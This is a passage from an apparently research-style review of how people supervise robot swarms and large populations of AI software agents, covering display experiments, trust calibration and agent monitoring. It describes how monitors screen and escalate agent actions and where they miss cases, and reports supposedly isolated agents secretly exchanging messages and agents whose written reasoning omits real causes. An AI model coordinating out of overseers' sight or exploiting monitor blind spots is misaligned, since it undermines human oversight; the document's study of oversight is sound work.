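In the OFFSET shift with two commanders, one took the west side of the town and the other took the east. The west commander felt that this lowered the workload, but the east commander felt that it raised it, because the two had to talk more and because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary. Neither could see what the other was preparing until the order went out. The zero percent overload in the table is for the west commander only, because the researchers did not measure the east commander.

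Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) tested four versions of a display in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*. Eighteen students worked in pairs, using tablets to direct nine real robots that had to move six objects to a goal within eight minutes. Each pair played four games, one with each version.

- The first version gave no information about the robots' tasks or the partner's actions.
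- The central version drew each robot's heading and task over the robot on the screen. It also showed the partner's commands, but only for robots and objects in the tablet's view.
- The peripheral version put panels at the edges of the screen with an icon for every robot and object, warnings of faults, and the partner's last three actions. A participant could also mark an object as reserved.
- The mixed version combined the central and peripheral displays.

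The table gives the order of participants' ratings for measures on which the four versions differed significantly.

| Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Amount of information | Mixed, central and peripheral tied, none |
| Understanding the partner's intentions | Mixed, peripheral, central, none |
| Understanding the robots | Central, peripheral, mixed, none |
| Clarity of information | Central, peripheral, mixed, none |
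| Overall trust | Peripheral, mixed, central and none tied |
| Least effort | Mixed, central, peripheral, none |
| Least frustration | Peripheral, mixed, central, none |

Participants preferred the mixed version overall, although they found it less clear than either part alone. Labels on the robots seem to have helped participants keep track of the robots, and panels seem to have helped them keep track of each other. A reservation mark on the shared map might also have helped the OFFSET commanders near their boundary.

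The order within each row is uncertain because the statistical tests show that some of the four versions differ, but not which ones. The version with no information came last or tied for last on every measure in the table, and it could account for much of the difference. Participants rated their own awareness rather than being tested on it. Mental demand and points scored did not differ significantly between versions. The pairs improved with practice over the four games, which could have hidden an effect on their scores.

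In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021) moved the task to simulated robots that people controlled through a web browser. Their two studies involved 48 participants. The first varied what the screen showed and whether partners communicated by voice, through the display, both ways or not at all. The second examined information loss, defined as longer gaps between the pictures on the screen, and included cases where some people lost more information than others.

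Unequal loss is a particular danger because the system carries out whichever order arrives last. Suppose one supervisor's picture updates every second and the other's every ten seconds. The first supervisor moves a robot away from an obstacle. The second still sees the robot in its old position and sends it somewhere else to correct the problem, so an order based on older information overrides the first. The display could prevent this by showing each supervisor how old the other's picture is, or by requiring confirmation before an order replaces a recent one.

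### When should people trust a swarm?

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. People who trust it too much miss its errors, while people who trust it too little do work that it could have done.

OFFSET provides an example of justified distrust. In shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the dispatcher could assign either kind to an order. One commander had to launch only simulated aircraft and knew that a mistake could endanger the safety crew, so the commander picked each vehicle by hand. That was the right decision, but it brought back the robot-by-robot work that swarms are supposed to remove. Both commanders found that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for anything else. Encouraging the commander to trust the dispatcher as it was would have been dangerous. The remedy was a dispatcher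 that could be limited to simulated vehicles and list its choices before launch.

Accepting a swarm's advice as often as it is right does not make a supervisor's trust well calibrated. Suppose 80 of a swarm's 100 recommendations are correct, and a supervisor accepts 80 at random. On average, the supervisor accepts 64 correct recommendations and rejects four wrong ones, for 68 good decisions. Accepting everything would give 80. Just making the supervisor more or less trusting overall would not improve on that. The supervisor needs to know which recommendations are doubtful, so a display should show when the swarm is likely to be wrong.

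It also matters whether people trust the group or its individual members, because the same robots deserve different levels of trust in different tasks. If each robot works with a probability of 95 percent and failures are independent, a search that needs any 150 of 200 robots will almost certainly have enough, but a lift that needs all four robots in a team will have them only 81 percent of the time. In the last OFFSET shift, a commander ordered five aircraft to deal with a target that required several at once, and only one took off. For a task like that, the supervisor needs to know about individual vehicles even if the fleet as a whole is doing well.

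When a supervisor steers a swarm closely, a good result may be due to the supervisor, so it is weaker evidence that the swarm could manage alone. Nam, Walker and colleagues have modelled trust in swarms at different levels of autonomy. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026) cites their work as evidence that people's perceptions of swarms matter.

### Judging a swarm by how it looks

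Miyauchi and colleagues studied what makes a swarm seem warm (friendly and cooperative) or competent. They simulated ten small robots that searched a square arena for a hidden target. A robot that found the target broadcast the find to its neighbours for a set time before going there. The researchers combined five speeds, five distances between robots and five broadcasting times into 125 versions of the swarm. Ninety people each watched 15 versions and rated them from 1 to 7.

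Observers rated swarms as warmer when they broadcast for longer and as more competent when they spread out more. If the estimates are per second and per centimetre, the longest broadcast added about 0.7 points of warmth over the shortest, and the widest spacing added about 0.6 points of competence over the closest. Speed had no significant effect on either rating. Observers therefore seem to have overlooked it, even though it was visible and affected how long the swarm took to finish.

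They also preferred swarms that seemed warm and competent over those that finished quickly. On a common scale, perceived competence had a weight of 0.92 in predicting preference, perceived warmth 0.74 and actual performance 0.12. The difference is probably exaggerated, because the same person rated competence, warmth and preference straight after each video. A good general impression would have raised all three ratings but not affected the finishing time, which came from the simulator.

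In a second study, 16 people each steered one of the ten robots. The swarms that observers had rated highly still scored well, but their ratings fell, while those of the low-rated swarms rose. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to people taking part rather than watching. Chance could produce the same pattern, because only about 11 people had rated each swarm in the first study, and unusually high or low scores would tend to move back towards the average when new people gave ratings. The second study did not measure preference, so the preference result applies only to observers.

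Miyauchi and colleagues recommend designing swarms to be likable as well as to perform well. This carries a risk for a supervisor, because wider spacing could make a swarm look more capable even in a task where that spacing breaks communication links. The supervisor might then leave the swarm alone for too long. A display could counter this first impression by showing how often and how quickly the swarm has completed the same task before.

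## What carries over to large populations of AI software agents?

An AI software agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, covers how well the AI company can oversee the agents on its own systems. In August, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, puts the number at over 30,000. In the experiments described so far, the largest swarm that participants watched had 2,048 robots.

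These agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 370 every second, so nobody could read everything they did. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a software monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system examines the agents' records afterwards and sends about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, but only about 50 a week reach a person.

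The August count is probably out of date. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's internal use of its language model, Claude, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, measured at customer prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62 percent from September. Both figures measure the amount of work agents do rather than the number of agents.

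Anthropic has just over 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia, so 30,000 agents would be eight or nine per employee. That is close to the fan-out of seven in the earlier example of independent robots. For an average employee, supervising agents is more like managing a small team than a swarm, but some people use agents much more than average. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile uses nearly ten times as much as the median researcher. Whoever is responsible for all the agents at once has to supervise a swarm-sized group.

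Even a small team of agents can produce too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. In response, employees have built tools to make the agents' work visible. Inc. Russia's account of the study adds that agents spend 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to reply. This doesn't prove that the employees are overloaded, since an agent that finishes in the evening may wait until morning.

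### How software agents differ from swarm robots

| Feature | Robot swarm | Software agents | Consequence for a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of one unit | Follows a few local rules | Can plan and revise its own work | One agent's record can explain a whole task |
| Location | A position in physical space | No position, only tasks, files and messages | There is no centroid, hull or map to draw |
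| Source of behaviour | Rules that usually stay fixed | Instructions in ordinary language, and goals that change with them | Yesterday's normal pattern may not apply today |
| Account of reasons | None, though its sensor data can be false | Written reasons, which can be incomplete or false | The supervisor needs evidence that the agent did not write |

The SAT model fits a single software agent better than a swarm robot, because the agent has goals and reasoning to show. But the agent's written reasoning may leave out the real cause of an action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if the person can independently see what the system is doing, which supports the last row of the table.

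A large population of agents is not necessarily a swarm. If each agent works on its own task for a different person, the agents resemble independent robots, and the supervisor's effort grows with their number. If a central program assigns the tasks, the arrangement resembles the OFFSET vehicles and their dispatcher. The lessons about emergent behaviour apply most directly when agents influence one another without a central plan.

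### Biases that appear only in groups

The clearest evidence that groups of language models can behave like swarms comes from a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). Software repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games, but its instructions did not mention a wider population, and it earned points only for matching its current partner.

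The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024. The whole population settled on one letter with every model, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed about as quickly.

Every model's populations favoured certain letters, although each letter should have won about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. For two of the models, this happened even though agents with an empty memory showed no significant preference among the ten letters.

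A simpler version with only the letters Q and M shows how such a bias can develop. Agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game and 48.7 percent in their second, neither significantly different from half. In their third game, they chose M 56.3 percent of the time.

The difference came from how the agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. As more agents used M, M succeeded more often and still more agents adopted it.

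Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias by giving a single agent different memories of past games, so tests of single agents can find it if they include the right histories. But there can be too many histories to test them all. With two letters, each game has four possible outcomes, so five games have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories. With ten letters, five games have ten billion. Running a population is a practical way to find out which histories occur and what they lead to.

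The agents described as "unbiased" may also have had a slight initial preference for one letter. With 10,000 first choices, an observed share of 50.8 percent is compatible with a true share of 51.5 percent, and the theory behind the game predicts that a population will amplify such a preference. This may have contributed to the result, although it would not explain why the agents responded so differently to the same failures when the letters were swapped.

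The researchers then took populations that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2 percent with one model, about one agent in 48, to 67 percent with another. These extremes are not strictly comparable, because the model with the lower threshold had a larger population and a shorter memory. Agreement on the weaker letter was easier to overturn, and in Llama 3.1 populations it collapsed without any added agents.

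Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data, and that agreement is trivial if agents keep using whichever letter last succeeded. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that different pairs start with different letters, so pairs that kept their first successful letter would block wider agreement. When the researchers asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, the models always answered one player.

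The reply is convincing about the collapses and reversals, because a memorised rule of repeating a success would not produce them. The dispute matters less for supervision than for a theory of conventions, because wherever the tendency comes from, checking each agent at the start would miss the letter the group was heading towards. But the experiment does not show how often such biases affect useful work, since a choice between two letters has no right answer and every population consisted of copies of one model.

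### How groups of agents fail

Research on working systems also finds failures between agents. Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records from seven software frameworks for multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the failures concerned how designers had specified the system, 37 percent misalignment between agents and 21 percent the checking of results. It mentions more than 200 records, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions more than 1,600, so the percentages may describe only part of the data.

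Each category creates a different problem for a display. If one agent misreads another's message, both agents' records may look reasonable until someone compares them. If the instructions are ambiguous, all the agents may make the same mistake, and none will stand out. If nobody checks the results properly, the number of completed tasks is unreliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that more capable models alone will not prevent all these failures, because a badly organised group of capable members can still fail.

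Other failures are easier to see. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents, including some in which agents got stuck in loops, kept retrying or used up their budgets. Ranking agents by cost or number of repeated actions would put many of these agents near the top.

Communication problems might also give early warning. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies them and allows a failure to have several causes. But the study concentrated on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If the same signs are common in discussions that end well, most alarms based on them would be false, as with a fault detector in a mostly healthy swarm.

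### What is known about the people who monitor them

A swarm supervisor's main job is to supervise, but someone using software agents also has their own work to finish. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes users who pursue a goal while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and trying to foresee consequences. The paper describes the mental demands as substantial and current interfaces as poorly designed for them.

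Several tools address parts of this problem, but the evidence about their users is thin.

- AGDebugger, which Epperson and colleagues present in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), shows the messages between agents and an overview of long conversations. The user can send new messages, or return the agents to an earlier point, change a message and continue from there.
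- *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for observing and steering fleets of long-running agents. Its user study was small and its participants were similar to one another. The paper leaves experiments with live human steering, preferably of many agents, to future work.
- *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could skip live monitoring and review the results afterwards.
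- *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes a dashboard that combines information from thousands of agents. It presents the dashboard as a way to manage them in an informed manner.

The last claim needs a test like the one Roundtree and colleagues gave their colony displays, with questions about the group that have known answers and decisions of known quality. A developer who reviews one finished task has a different job from a supervisor who must notice that 300 of 30,000 agents have started making the same mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes research on multi-agent workflows as helping developers find errors and improve the design, which is closer to repair than to live supervision.

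### Which lessons transfer?

Group-level summaries should also work for agents, because a supervisor cannot follow every member of a large population individually, whether it consists of robots or agents. However, the groupings need to change. Nearby robots often face the same wall or wind, whereas agents are more likely to share a problem if they use the same model, instructions, files or tools. A display could let the supervisor regroup the agents by any of these.

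A graph of which agents exchange messages could replace the map, but some measures of a swarm's health would need to be interpreted differently. More communication links usually help a swarm, but an unexpected link between agents that should be working separately is a warning sign. Algebraic connectivity would not help detect such links, because it stays at zero as long as even one agent has no links. The size of the largest connected group would be more useful, since it would rise from 1 to 200 if 200 of 1,000 isolated agents joined into one network. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. This is evidence that viewing agents one at a time can miss coordination.

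Outlier ranking also carries over. In Anthropic's figures, only 50 of 100,000 records a week reach people, so the ranking determines almost everything they see. If each record took ten minutes to read, the 50 would take about eight hours a week, and reading all 100,000 would occupy more than 400 people full time.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists coverage, latency and escalation rate as the three measures Anthropic uses for its monitoring. A monitor could cover every action within seconds and escalate cases at a steady rate, yet still rank the wrong cases highest. People could check the ranking by reading a random sample of the records it left out. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the share of serious cases could still be as high as 1 percent, or about 1,000 a week. A useful check therefore needs a fairly large sample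 or many weeks of sampling.

Comparing agents with others on the same kind of task would reduce false alarms. For example, an agent that deletes files is unusual among agents writing reports but normal among agents clearing storage. This comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the agents make, just as robots with the same clogged wheels would look normal when compared with one another.

Displays that show agreement within a swarm need new evidence before anyone relies on them for software agents. Robots' headings can be compared directly, but two software agents can use the same words for different plans. Agents can also agree because of pressure to conform. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which debate between agents suppressed correct minority views. A display should therefore keep the answers that agents gave before they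 read one another's.

Agents that answer separately may still make the same errors. Suppose five agents each give a wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. If all five run on the same model and always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 5 percent of the time, and the vote will be unanimous each time, so the supervisor can't use disagreement to spot the errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* relies on redundancy and consensus to make agents reliable, so the benefit of its approach depends on how much the agents' errors differ.

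Waiting for a group to settle is the lesson least certain to carry over. In the naming game, disagreement in the fifth round was normal, and a supervisor who only wanted the agents to agree on a letter could have left them alone. But waiting might have made it harder to get them to choose a particular letter, because overturning a settled choice sometimes required most of the population to be committed to another one. The researchers added committed agents only after agreement had formed, so they did not test whether fewer would have been enough earlier.

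Many software agents also have no group behavior that needs time to settle. A flock left alone keeps averaging its headings, but an agent that has asked its user a question makes no progress until it gets an answer, so neglect benevolence is no reason to delay that answer. A monitor can also hold a software agent's action for approval before it happens, which is an advantage over detecting a robot's collision afterward.

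Testing explanations should be easier with software agents than with robots. Testing an explanation of why a swarm stopped requires simulating the robots and their surroundings, whereas AGDebugger can return the actual software agents to a saved point and change one message. The supervisor would still need several runs without the change for comparison, because a language model may respond differently to the same message. A reset also cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent.

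### When 98 percent of tasks are complete

Suppose a company gives 1,000 agents one invoice each to prepare, and the summary reports that 98 percent of the tasks are complete. The other 20 have failed. If the failures are unrelated, retrying them may be enough. But suppose 25 of the invoices need data from an old customer database that is rejecting most logins.

| Invoices | Number | Expected failures if unrelated | Failures if the database is the cause |
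|---|---|---|---|
| Need the old database | 25 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Do not need it | 975 | 19.5 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The summary is the same in both cases, but tomorrow's results could differ. If 400 of tomorrow's 1,000 invoices need the database and it still causes 80 percent of those to fail, 320 will fail and the completion rate will drop to 68 percent. A display that grouped failures by what the tasks had in common would let the supervisor repair the database today. It would need a strict threshold for reporting a pattern, because testing 200 unrelated groupings with a 5 percent chance of error in each would produce about ten meaningless patterns.

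An error common to the 980 completed invoices would be worse than the 20 failures, because the company would send out the completed invoices but not the failed ones. Suppose the instructions do not specify whether the listed prices include tax, and every agent makes the same wrong assumption. All 980 invoices are wrong, although each agent truthfully reported that it finished. No agent is an outlier, and a display of agreement would show perfect consensus.

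A second group of agents checking the invoices could make the same assumption and approve them all. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, including assumptions about incomplete requirements. Monitors must also locate evidence that the user can check. If a monitor can do this reliably, a display could combine the results into one line, such as "980 agents assumed that prices exclude tax."

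A person can also check a random sample. If every invoice is wrong, someone who knows the correct rule will see the error in the first one they check. If 98 of the 980 contain the error, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only ten contain it, the chance is 27 percent.

The summary should therefore separate what the agents reported from what someone has verified, as in "980 reported complete, 30 checked by a person, 3 wrong." Three errors in 30 could mean anywhere from about 20 to 260 wrong invoices among the 980, so the supervisor should hold the whole batch until someone finds the cause.
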